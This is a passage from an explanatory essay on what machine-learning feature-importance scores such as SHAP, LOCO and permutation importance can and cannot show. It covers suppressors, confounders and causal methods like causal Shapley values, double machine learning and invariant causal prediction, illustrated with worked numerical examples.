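where a model's excess loss is how much worse it does than the best possible model. Suppose a feature truly reduces the loss by 0.5. If the full model is 0.1 worse than the best possible and the retrained one is 0.3 worse, the estimate will be about 0.7 even with unlimited test cases. Testing on more cases reduces only the sampling error, whose typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases.

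People often summarise a feature's SHAP values by averaging their absolute values over all cases. This can make a useless feature appear to have some importance. Even if its true SHAP values are all zero, errors in the estimates will be positive for some cases and negative for others, and taking absolute values stops them from cancelling.

In October 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues gave the first method for putting confidence intervals around this average and around the average squared value. They treat both as properties of the data, not of one model. Putting a trained model into the formula would give valid intervals only if the model's error shrank faster than 1/√n, which they consider unattainable. They therefore add correction terms that cancel the largest part of the error, which makes the intervals valid for large samples. The original method for LOCO intervals required setting aside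 part of the data, and *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) removes that requirement.

This is progress, but it has limits. Whitehouse and colleagues assume that any mix of one case's features with another's could occur. The assumption fails when one feature is an exact copy of another, and it would fail in the bike data if no January day could be as hot as July. A narrow interval around a SHAP value also doesn't help someone who needs a LOCO score.

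### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The objections so far concern what a score reveals about the data. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and similar scores can also fail to reveal how the model itself behaves. People often use these scores to decide whether changing a feature would change a prediction. In one study of cancer trials, for example, researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the trial's result. This kind of inference can be wrong, because the pupil's absences had a value of zero although they changed the model's predictions.

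The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its average prediction over some baseline, as they did for the pupil. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

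Bilodeau and colleagues also assume that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces further away, as moderately sized neural networks can. They require the baseline to include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of the case.

The reason for the result is already visible with one feature. Suppose the baseline is x = 0, the case is x = 1, and there are two models:

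model A: x

model B: 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

Models A and B both predict 0 at the baseline and 1 for the case, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of 1 in both. Yet raising x slightly from 1 raises the prediction of model A and lowers that of model B. The score includes changes in the prediction on the way from the baseline, which may be unrelated to how the prediction changes near the case.

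The theorem extends this to any number of features and any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. Suppose someone uses only a feature's score to judge whether raising the feature would raise or lower the prediction. Let p be their lowest chance of being right among the models where it would rise, and q the lowest among those where it would fall. Then

p + q ≤ 1

They could do equally well by tossing a coin, which gives ½ + ½.

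This result covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on models trained in the ordinary way. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as LIME and the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with the feature), sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

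SHAP satisfies completeness and linearity, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But these two properties do not help with the question people usually ask.

The theorem still allows some conclusions about how a model behaves. If the model is linear, the scores recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, people can change the feature many times and observe the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change faster than its input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number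 of features, so this method would not work for a whole image. But the calculation suggests that DeGrave and colleagues were right to swap the markers on their X-rays instead of relying on the saliency maps.

Permutation importance, conditional importance and LOCO fall outside the theorem, because they measure accuracy over many cases and do not divide up one prediction.

### What a carefully chosen score can establish

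Conditional importance supports the strongest conclusion about the data. Suppose a feature adds no information about the target once the other features are known. Replacing its values with others that fit the rest of the case then produces data with the same statistical pattern as the real data, so any model will have the same average loss on both. If the loss changes by more than sampling error can explain, this shows that the feature has a conditional association with the target. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, as long as the replacement values are realistic.

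Other scores need more assumptions. In their 2024 guide, Ewald and colleagues work out what a non-zero score implies for each:

| Question about the data | Score | What a non-zero score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature informative on its own? | Gain from the feature alone | Best possible models |
| Is the feature informative on its own? | Permutation importance | Feature independent of the others among cases with the same target value |
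| Does it add to all the others? | Conditional importance | Realistic replacement values |
| Does it add to all the others? | LOCO | Best possible models |
| Does it add to a chosen group? | Gain from adding it to that group | Best possible models |

Researchers cannot be sure they have the best possible model, so in practice they have to use very good ones and treat small scores with suspicion. The condition for permutation importance is rarely realistic.

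A score of zero is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a feature can be associated with the target and still score zero. Suppose bike rentals vary more at weekends than on weekdays but have the same average. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts averages, so the day of the week doesn't improve its predictions and the feature's importance is zero. Researchers can conclude from a zero score that a feature adds nothing only if the model gives the best possible probabilities for every value of the target, not just the best average.

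Sometimes researchers don't need a model. Ewald and colleagues point out that statisticians can test directly whether two variables are associated, with or without holding others fixed. For a single feature and the target, such a test is usually simpler than training a black box and interpreting it. Importance scores are more attractive when there are many features and nobody knows in advance how they combine.

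Suppose wind speed has a conditional importance clearly above zero in the bike data, across many good models. This would be strong evidence that wind speed helps predict rentals even when we already know the season, the temperature and all the other recorded features. As *xplainfi* (2026) warns about such scores in general, it would not show that wind affects how many people rent a bike.

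## Why can a feature be important without being a cause?

A feature is important to a model if it carries information the model can use, and it can do that without causing the target. It may share a cause with the target, be an effect of the target, or help the model interpret another feature. A cause can also have zero importance. Better training and more data do not remove this mismatch between importance and causation, because it affects even the best possible model.

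### A common cause that nobody recorded

Suppose Z affects both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y:

X = Z + noise

Y = 2Z + noise

Z and the two noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 1. If researchers record X but not Z, the best straight line for predicting Y has a slope of

(covariance of X and Y) / (variance of X) = 2/2 = 1

so the prediction rises by 1 for each unit of X. But setting X from outside would do nothing to Y. If the researchers add Z to the model, the weight on X falls to 0, which is its true effect, and Z gets a weight of 2.

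A better importance score would not have helped, because conditional importance holds fixed only the other features that somebody recorded. With X as the only feature, shuffling it raises the average squared loss from 3 to 7. In the bike data, wind could be important in the same way if windy days also tended to bring sudden showers that nobody recorded.

A missing common cause can even reverse the apparent sign of an effect, as in Lipton's flu example. Suppose a vaccine halves everyone's risk of flu, from 20 to 10 per cent for frail people and from 4 to 2 per cent for others. Among 1,000 people, 240 of the 300 frail people get the vaccine, and so do 140 of the other 700. About 27 of the 380 vaccinated people then catch flu (7.1 per cent), compared with about 34 of the 620 unvaccinated (5.5 per cent). A model without information about frailty will associate vaccination with higher risk, although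 the vaccine lowers the risk for everyone who gets it.

### A cause that works through another feature

Now suppose that X does affect Y, but only through M:

M = 2X + noise

Y = M + noise

Raising X by 1 raises Y by 2. But a model that receives both X and M predicts Y from M and gives X a weight of 0, because X adds no information about Y beyond what M provides. The permutation importance, conditional importance and LOCO importance of X are therefore also 0.

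In the school example, tutoring in Portuguese might get an importance score of zero in a model that also knows how well each pupil reads. If tutoring helps pupils with maths by improving their reading, a school that cancelled it because of that score would harm their maths. The zero correctly indicates only that tutoring has no effect on maths apart from its effect on reading.

Adding Z to the model corrects the weight on X, but adding M makes it misleading. The two cases look alike in the data because in both, X predicts Y on its own but stops improving the prediction once the model includes the other variable. To decide which weight to trust, researchers need to know whether the other variable affects X or X affects it, and they cannot learn that from these data.

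### Symptoms

Effects of the target are often excellent predictors of it. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have an infection. Ninety of them have a fever, and so do 90 of the 900 uninfected patients. The probability of infection is 10 per cent overall, but 50 per cent among patients with a fever and about 1 per cent among those without. A drug that lowered the fever would reduce a model's estimate of the risk without curing the infection.

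Nobody would mistake fever for the cause of an illness, but it is easier to mistake an unfamiliar protein or a region of the brain for a cause. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, a linear model explained 94 per cent of the variation in the target and gave five features weights between 0.32 and 0.34 in absolute value, but three of those features did not cause the target. They point out that a model may use causes of the target, effects of it, and other causes of those effects.

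### Breakfast and diabetes

Other causes of an effect are the hardest of these to recognise, because they may have no connection with the target until the model takes a third variable into account. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading follows

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

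where diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the others. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes. Carbohydrates at breakfast average 60 grams, with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. What patients ate that morning neither affects whether they have diabetes nor predicts it. Glucose is a collider, because breakfast and diabetes both raise it.

The best possible estimate starts from the log-odds before the test, ln(0.15/0.85) ≈ −1.735, and adds the evidence from the reading:

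log-odds of diabetes = −1.735 + 0.4 × (glucose − 105 − 0.4 × carbohydrates)

The bracket compares the reading with the midpoint between the readings to expect with and without diabetes. That midpoint depends on breakfast, so the estimate does too. For a reading of 130, the results are:

| Carbohydrates eaten | Expected reading without diabetes | Expected reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes |
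|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 93 | 133 | 0.99 |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 0.21 |
| 100 g | 125 | 165 | 0.0004 |

A breakfast with 100 grams of carbohydrates is enough to explain the reading. One with 20 grams is not, so diabetes becomes by far the more likely explanation. Multiplying out the bracket gives carbohydrates a weight of −0.16, so every ten extra grams divide the odds of diabetes by about five.

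Carbohydrates are a suppressor here, a feature that improves prediction only by removing noise from another feature. A doctor using glucose alone would misdiagnose about 5 per cent of patients at best, but one who also knew about breakfast could reduce this to 1.5 per cent. A doctor who knew only about breakfast could do no better than call every patient healthy, which would be wrong for about 15 per cent of them.

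When Martin and Haufe computed Shapley values from simulated data, high carbohydrate intake received negative values. If these values measured effects, they would mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. People reject that conclusion because they know something about diabetes, but they might not be able to with less familiar variables. A feature that really did protect people could also receive negative values, so the values alone are not enough to tell whether a feature is protective.

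Here, checking each feature on its own exposes the mistake, because carbohydrates alone do not predict diabetes. But this check does not always work. In the exclusive-or example, no coin was useful on its own, even though the prediction depended on combining them. A suppressor can also carry information of its own. In Martin and Haufe's second simulation, the patients had fasted and the features were glucose, long-term average blood sugar and body mass index. A high body mass index on its own went with a higher risk of diabetes, but its Shapley values indicated a lower risk, because for a given glucose reading, a high body mass index partly explains the reading and so makes diabetes less likely.

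Martin and Haufe found signs of the same pattern in real measurements of proteins whose causal relations were already known. High levels of the protein PKC went with slightly higher levels of the target protein, but PKC's Shapley values were mixed or negative. PKC is connected to the target through several colliders, which could explain the difference.

### Simple models have the same problem

Anyone can read the weight of −0.16, so the confusion about breakfast does not come from opacity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe the problem in brain research, where scientists often use linear models to work out from recordings what a person is doing or perceiving. Suppose one sensor picks up the brain signal of interest together with the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The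 best model subtracts one from the other:

signal = sensor 1 − sensor 2

The two sensors get weights of equal size, although the second contains none of the signal. In another example, the uninformative sensor needs twice the weight of the informative one. The informative sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and the uninformative sensor only 0.04, but their weighted combination has a correlation of 0.92.

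Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. They simulated 100 data sets with 64 sensors each and compared the models' weights with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on how they fitted the model. Large weights appeared in a corner of the sensor grid that had no signal, consistently enough that they would have passed a significance test. Forcing most of the weights to zero does not solve the problem, because the model may need a sensor that records only noise.

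For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose a simple correction, which replaces each sensor's weight with

covariance of the sensor's reading with the model's output

In the heartbeat example, the output is the pure signal. The second sensor does not vary with the output, so the sensor's corrected value is 0. In the simulations, the corrected patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with the true one. The correction also helped with a real recording from 59 electrodes on a person's scalp. A single source in the brain could account almost perfectly for each of five corrected patterns (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98), but not for the raw weights (0.27 to 0.56).

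The corrected values show where in the brain a signal is associated with the mental state, but not whether activity there produces that state, results from it or merely accompanies it.

### How popular methods treat suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023), Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested whether explanation methods can tell suppressors from informative features. They generated 100 data sets of 8×8-pixel images and trained linear classifiers to sort the images into two classes. The signal that distinguished the classes appeared in the two left corners, and a distracting pattern unrelated to the class appeared in the two upper corners. The upper left corner therefore mixed signal with distraction, and a classifier could subtract the distraction by using the upper right corner, which contained only the distraction.

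No pixels in the right half of the images were associated with the class, but SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and several methods designed for neural networks all gave importance to the upper right corner, even when the classifier was almost perfectly accurate. Permutation importance gave that corner much more importance than the lower left corner, which contained only signal. The researchers scored each method by how well it separated associated pixels from the others, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, and SHAP did moderately well. The methods that came close to 1 included Haufe and colleagues' correction and a version of it for neural networks.

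The data were artificial and had strong suppressors by design, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in practice. But it is not an accident of one data set. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores exactly for a case with two features. One feature is the target plus noise, and the other is only noise, which has correlation c with the noise in the first. The best model then satisfies

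weight of suppressor = −c × (s₁/s₂) × weight of informative feature

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two noises. The weight is zero only if c is zero (or the first feature has no noise to remove). Permutation importance, which for a linear model depends on the square of the weight, is then positive whenever the noises are correlated. So is the increase in error when someone deletes the suppressor from the model. The corrected value is exactly zero. One version of Shapley values also gave this suppressor zero, but Martin and Haufe point out that the result holds only for that example and that version.

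These tests count a feature as important only if it is associated with the target on its own. This standard is reasonable for finding markers of a disease. Wilming, Budding and colleagues give the example of a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model would use sex to adjust the marker, and a doctor who saw that sex was important might wrongly infer that one sex was more at risk. But the standard is too strict for explaining what the model does, because the model does use sex.

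### A causal claim about the software

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, provide the best defence of importance scores against these objections. They distinguish a person's true features from the inputs that somebody enters into the software. The inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the true features may be. Predicting what happens when someone changes an input therefore requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world:

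average output after do(chosen inputs = x) = average of f(x, other inputs)

Here f is the model, and the other inputs vary as they normally do. The common version of SHAP uses this average. SHAP's inventors treated it as a rough substitute for filling in only values that match the case, but Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the right choice.

A model can ignore one of two features that always match. If an attribution method fills in a missing feature only with values that match the known one, the ignored feature still gets some of the credit, as body mass index did in Chen and colleagues' health data. If the missing feature can vary independently of the known one, the ignored feature gets 0, which is correct for anyone asking what the model does.

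For the patient with a reading of 130, changing the carbohydrate entry from 20 to 100 lowers the estimated probability of diabetes from 0.99 to 0.0004. This is a real causal effect within the software, and it could matter a great deal to a doctor worried about typing errors. But Janzing and colleagues state that the Y in their formula is "the output of the system and not a property of the external world". They defend the scores by giving up any claim about whether a feature affects diabetes, grades or bike rentals.

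Their defence does not even cover every question about the model's output. In the example where X affects Y only through M, entering a higher X leaves the prediction unchanged, because the model predicts from M alone. But raising X by 1 in the world would raise M by 2, and the model's next prediction would also rise by 2. Molnar and colleagues point out that a real intervention on one feature may change others. A rejected loan applicant who takes a better-paid job will also have spent less time in their current job, so a score for income alone may not show how the bank's model will respond.

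*Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, which uses a model to learn how brain structure relates to age and cognition, objects to Janzing and colleagues' advice on different grounds. Letting inputs vary freely means imagining that one brain region could be any size regardless of the others, so the study prefers Shapley values that account for the links between regions. This is sensible for studying associations, but it doesn't make the values causal. Martin and Haufe used values of this kind in the breakfast example, and the suppressor still looked protective.

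### Causal readings in published research

Many researchers treat explanations of a model as evidence about the real outcome. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, and judged that 42.5 per cent made this mistake. The share was 16.1 per cent in leading journals. A typical misreading is that positive SHAP values show a variable's "facilitative effect" on the outcome, when they show only how it contributed to the model's predictions.

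The 42.5 per cent includes all claims about the data, not just causal ones, and a carefully chosen score can support some claims about association. But Wang and colleagues also cite Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda (2023), who argued that SHAP explanations reveal what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and used them to recommend actions to managers. A hotel that followed such advice could waste money if, for instance, guests who were already happy wrote more favourably about the furniture.

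Wang and colleagues also tested how well the scores recover true effects, using 81 simulated data sets in which the features themselves produced the outcome. This setting favours the scores, because no feature was an effect of the outcome. On average, SHAP and LIME did well at finding the direction and relative strength of the effects. But SHAP's ranking of the features sometimes correlated at only about 0.5 with the true ranking, and users would have had no reliable way to tell when. Correlation between features made the scores less accurate than any other factor did. In one data set, the same feature ranked anywhere from first to eleventh out of 20 across ten models with almost the same accuracy.

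The ranking was more likely to be right when equally accurate models agreed on it (the correlation was 0.79 for SHAP). Agreement is therefore a useful check on the problems Wang and colleagues simulated, but it cannot reveal a missing common cause. If Z is absent from the data, every accurate model will rely on X and rank it as important.

*A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments* calls Shapley values a well-established method for "quantifying causal effects" and says they give useful guidance for treatment. The paper describes its models as causal, so this is not necessarily a mistake. But Shapley's formula only divides a total among the inputs, so any causal meaning would have to come from the models' assumptions. The paper adds that the values do not necessarily predict what treatment will change, partly because an operation may alter several variables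 at once and patients adjust how they walk.

*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* lists embryo quality and the woman's age among the important features for predicting live birth after fertility treatment, but warns that this is not evidence that changing either would change the chance of a birth. The same caution applies more generally because, according to Sarpong and Commey, most feature-importance scores measure associations, and the assumptions that would make them causal are rarely stated and even more rarely true.

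## When can a black-box model support a causal conclusion?

A black-box model can support a causal conclusion if people add information that its training data lack. This can be assumptions about which variables affect which, data from settings where something has changed, or experimental results. Under the right assumptions, a common plot of a model's predictions shows a causal effect. Other methods use black-box models to estimate a causal effect without anyone interpreting the models.

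### A plot with the same formula as a causal effect

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. To draw one for the Portuguese grade, Laura would enter a grade of 8 for every pupil in her records, leave their other attributes alone and average the network's predictions. She would then do the same for 9, 10 and so on. In symbols,

partial dependence at x = average over all cases of f(x, c)

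where f is the model and c stands for a case's other features.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this matches the back-door adjustment, a formula that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for calculating the effect of an intervention from ordinary records:

average of Y after do(X = x) = average over all cases of E[Y | X = x, C = c]

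Here E[Y | X = x, C = c] is the average of Y among cases with those values. A model trained to minimise squared error estimates this average, so a good model's predictions can replace it in the formula.

In the flu example, the vaccine halved everyone's risk, but frail people were more likely to be vaccinated. If a model includes frailty as an input, its average prediction is 4.4% when everyone is vaccinated (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%) and 8.8% when nobody is (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 4%), so the plot correctly shows vaccination halving the risk. If the model leaves out frailty, the same plot shows vaccination raising the risk.

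Pearl's formula is valid if the other features C meet the back-door criterion. X must not affect any of these features, directly or indirectly. They must also block every back-door path, which is a route through the causal graph from X to Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path, in which case holding it fixed can open the path.

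Recording one more confounder is not always enough. Suppose a pupil's earlier grade affects both whether they get tutoring and how well they later do in maths, so Laura should hold it fixed. Suppose the earlier grade also depends on the parents' ambition, which makes tutoring more likely, and on the pupil's talent, which helps in maths. Among pupils with the same earlier grade, those with more ambitious parents will tend to be less talented, so tutoring will look less useful than it is. Laura can correct this by also holding ambition or talent fixed.

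### What the plot needs

Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a causal diagram and check the back-door criterion, and suitable plots. They try this on records of 506 areas around Boston, asking how air pollution affects house prices. They assume that pollution does not affect any of the other recorded features, such as crime, and that those features block every back-door path.

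Three kinds of black-box model gave similar results. Prices hardly changed as the concentration of nitrogen oxides rose, then dropped when it reached a certain level. Plotting a separate curve for each area showed the drop almost everywhere. The original 1978 study of these data had assumed a smooth relation. Zhao and Hastie don't claim to have refuted that assumption, because the drop might come from some unrecorded difference between the most polluted areas and the rest.

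Their first assumption is also open to doubt. The features include the share of poorer residents, and if dirty air drives richer people away, pollution affects that share. The plot would then leave out part of pollution's effect on prices.

A causal conclusion can also depend on how good the model is. When Zhao and Hastie used data on 398 car models to estimate how acceleration affects fuel economy, all three kinds of model gave a small effect, but not all in the same direction.

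A causal conclusion also requires overlap, which *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”* (Zhao, 2024) connects to extrapolation. If every frail person got the vaccine, the records would contain no unvaccinated frail people, and the model's estimate of their risk would be an extrapolation. Researchers can check the data for overlap, but observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door criterion, as *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes.

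### Direct and total effects

Many data sets include mediators, and a partial dependence plot then leaves out the part of the effect that passes through them. In the Boston data, houses far from the main employment centres tended to cost more. Zhao and Hastie treat this as the total effect of distance, since an area's other features are unlikely to determine where it is. The partial dependence plot holds those features fixed, so it shows only the direct effect. In the plot, the predicted price fell with distance, mainly very close to the centres. People seem to pay more to live near work if everything else is equal, but crime may be higher there, which could lower prices.

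Researchers who want the total effect can train a new model without the mediators. That doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model, such as a bank's. For this purpose, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, add equations for how the features affect one another. In their invented example, parents' income P affects a school's funding F, and both affect graduates' salaries S:

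F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

If income (P) is 0.5 and funding (F) is 0.3, the noise in funding is 0.05, and a model that has learned the second equation predicts a salary of 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. When income rises to 1, a partial dependence plot keeps funding at 0.3, so the predicted salary falls by 0.75 to −0.7. A causal dependence plot first recalculates funding as 2 + 0.05 = 2.05, so the predicted salary rises by 1 to 1.05.

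Both plots still describe the model. If it has learned the wrong relation between the features and the target, correct equations for the features do not fix that. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on data from these equations, its predictions rose with income for a given level of funding, even though true salaries fall as income rises. This is probably because income largely determines funding, so the training data contained few cases where one was high and the other low.

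### Importance scores with a causal graph

Shapley values can also take account of a causal graph. SHAP treats the features as if they had no effect on one another. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, let the other features respond when some are fixed:

v(S) = average of f(X) after do(features in S = their values for this case)

Suppose M = 2X + noise, where X and the noise both average 0, and a model uses M alone as its prediction of Y. For a case with X = 1 and M = 2, SHAP gives X a value of 0 and M a value of 2. With causal Shapley values, setting X to 1 raises M to 2 on average, so X adds 2 if it is set before M and nothing if it is set after. Averaging the two orders gives X and M 1 each. Unlike the SHAP values, these show that X matters, but they understate its effect, which is 2. The method divides credit among the features, so a feature's score depends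 on how many others share the credit.

Causal Shapley values still explain the model's output, so in the diabetes example they too make a large breakfast look protective, as Martin and Haufe found. A variant called do-Shapley uses the real outcome instead and gives every feature zero. That is right for someone who wants to prevent diabetes, since neither one breakfast nor a glucose reading causes it. But a doctor looking for signs of diabetes needs a score that is nonzero for glucose.

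Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley, observes the feature of interest but intervenes on the others. When feature X joins a group S, it adds

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

To score carbohydrates, the method imagines setting the glucose reading from outside. The reading then no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate reveals nothing about diabetes. To score glucose, it imagines setting breakfast from outside. Nothing else in the graph affects breakfast, so this is the same as observing it, and glucose keeps its importance. For the patient with a reading of 130 who ate 20 grams of carbohydrates, the values are:

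| | Glucose | Carbohydrates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| cc-Shapley values | 0.44 | 0 |

The ordinary Shapley values add up to 0.84, the difference between this patient's probability of diabetes and the average, but the cc-Shapley values don't, so they don't divide up the prediction. This loss seems acceptable because the cc-Shapley values remove the false impression about breakfast.

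But cc-Shapley values are not causal effects either. If Z affects both X and Y but X has no effect on Y, X still usually gets a non-zero value, because it predicts Y on its own. The method removes associations that come from holding a collider fixed but leaves those that come from a common cause.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it requires two trained models for every combination of a feature and a group of other features. Its variables must have a fixed meaning, which pixels lack. Researchers could instead use higher-level features of an image, such as whether an X-ray shows a chest tube. However, *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* warns that existing causal methods assume no unmeasured confounding between the features and the model's predictions, and that this assumption fails for such features.

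### Where the graph comes from

All these methods need a causal graph for the features, which an expert usually has to supply. The scores can be no more reliable than that graph. Publishing the graph still helps, because other experts can see its assumptions and dispute particular arrows.

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the graph from the data. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables are independent once some group of others is held fixed. The algorithm then adds some of the arrowheads by looking for associations that appear only when a collider is held fixed. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each link, and *Causal SHAP* uses these strengths to reweight the Shapley values.

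In one test on artificial data, smoking and stress both raised the risk of lung cancer and led people to drink more coffee. A standard version of SHAP gave coffee a substantial score, while Causal SHAP correctly gave it zero.

This worked because the data included smoking. If nobody had recorded it, coffee would have predicted cancer even among people with the same level of stress. The algorithm would have kept the link, and coffee might have been mistaken for a cause of cancer. Ng and colleagues assume there are no such hidden variables.

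Even with complete data, independence tests often cannot determine the direction of an arrow, which is why a confounder and a mediator can look alike. Martin and Haufe got further in simulations of 3,000 systems with an algorithm that can find the directions if all relations are linear and the noise is not normally distributed. This approach replaces assumptions about particular arrows with assumptions about the mathematical form of every relation.

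The evidence for Causal SHAP from real data is weak. Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of importance and measured how quickly its predictions improved. On data about irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP's AUC was 0.859, compared with 0.855 for standard SHAP. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, which was more than 0.02. The test also measures how well the features predict, so a high score would not show that the method had found causes.

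### Using black boxes without interpreting them

Someone who already has a causal graph may not need an importance score. If Laura wants to know what tutoring does to maths grades, she can estimate that one effect. Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018, does this with black-box models. Let T be a pupil's weekly hours of tutoring, Y the later maths grade, and Z the confounders, which were all recorded before the tutoring began.

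1. Train a model to predict Y from Z, without giving it T.
2. Train another model to predict T from Z.
3. Subtract each prediction from the true value, which leaves two residuals for every pupil.
4. Fit a straight line through the residuals. Its slope is the estimated effect of an hour of tutoring:

effect = Σ (T residual × Y residual) / Σ (T residual)²

For example, the models might predict two hours of tutoring and a grade of 9 for a pupil who had three hours and got 9.5. This pupil was one hour and half a point above the predictions. If the same ratio holds across all pupils, the estimated effect is half a point per hour of tutoring.

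To see why this works, suppose that Y = θT + g(Z) + noise, where θ is the true effect and g can be any function, however complicated. Subtracting the average of each side for pupils with the same Z removes g(Z) and leaves

Y residual = θ × (T residual) + noise

Researchers split the data and compute each pupil's residuals with models trained on other pupils. Otherwise, a model could memorise its training cases and produce residuals that are too small.

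The models' errors affect the estimate only through products of two errors. If both models' errors shrink to a tenth of their size, the resulting error in the estimate shrinks to a hundredth. A partial dependence plot from a single network lacks this protection. Training might also make that network rely too little on tutoring, because earlier grades carry some of the same information.

Nobody has to understand how either model works, so this is a strong counterexample to the idea that learning about causes from a black box requires interpreting it. However, people still have to understand the subject well enough to choose Z. If motivated pupils seek more tutoring and also study harder, and nobody has recorded motivation, their residuals will tend to be positive for both tutoring and grades, and the slope will be too high. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong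 number. Researchers who doubt that they have recorded every confounder can calculate a range of effects compatible with hidden confounders of a given strength.

The second model can also predict T too well, which is the overlap problem again. If the school assigned tutoring strictly by earlier grades, the model could learn the rule exactly. All the residuals for T would then be zero, leaving no variation to estimate the effect from.

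### Relations that stay the same

Data from several settings can provide some of the information that a single data set lacks. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction, which uses such data. If a group of features includes all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects, Y should depend on that group in the same way in every setting, unless something changes how Y comes about. Shortcuts such as a hospital's X-ray markers don't have this stable relationship with Y.

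Suppose X causes Y and Y causes W:

Y = X + noise

W = Y + noise

Both noises have a variance of 1. X has a variance of 1 at the first site and 4 at the second. Researchers who don't know the graph fit the best straight-line prediction of Y from every possible group of features at each site:

| Features used | Weights, first site | Weights, second site | Error variance, first and second site |
|---|---|---|---|
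| None | – | – | 2 and 5 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| W | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 |
| X and W | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The relation is stable for X alone and for X with W. The method reports only the features that appear in every stable group, here just X, the true cause. Choosing features by test score would have led to W, because W predicts Y better than X does at both sites.

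The method depends on the sites being different enough. If X had the same variance at both, every row of the table would be stable, including the one with no features, and the method would identify no causes. It also usually assumes that X and Y have no hidden common cause. It is designed so that, if its assumptions hold, it rarely identifies a feature as a cause when it isn't one.

Nastl and Hardt (2024) used a range of prediction tasks to test whether models work better in new settings if they use only causes. In every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate than models that used only causes, both in the original setting and in a new one. The models restricted to causes also lost at least as much accuracy between settings.

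The table shows how this can happen. Using W as well as X halves the error at both sites, because the shift affected only X. Suppose a third site measures W badly, with a noise variance of 9. The model that uses both features has an error variance of 2.5 there, while the model that uses only X stays at 1. Restricting a model to causes protects it against large changes in the other features, and the new settings in Nastl and Hardt's tests may not have differed enough for that protection to help. For a developer who expects moderate shifts, their advice to use all the features seems right.

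### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system able to cope with enough different shifts must have learned about causes. They consider an agent that observes some variables and makes a decision, which earns it a reward. The agent's regret is the average reward of the best possible decisions minus the average reward of its own.

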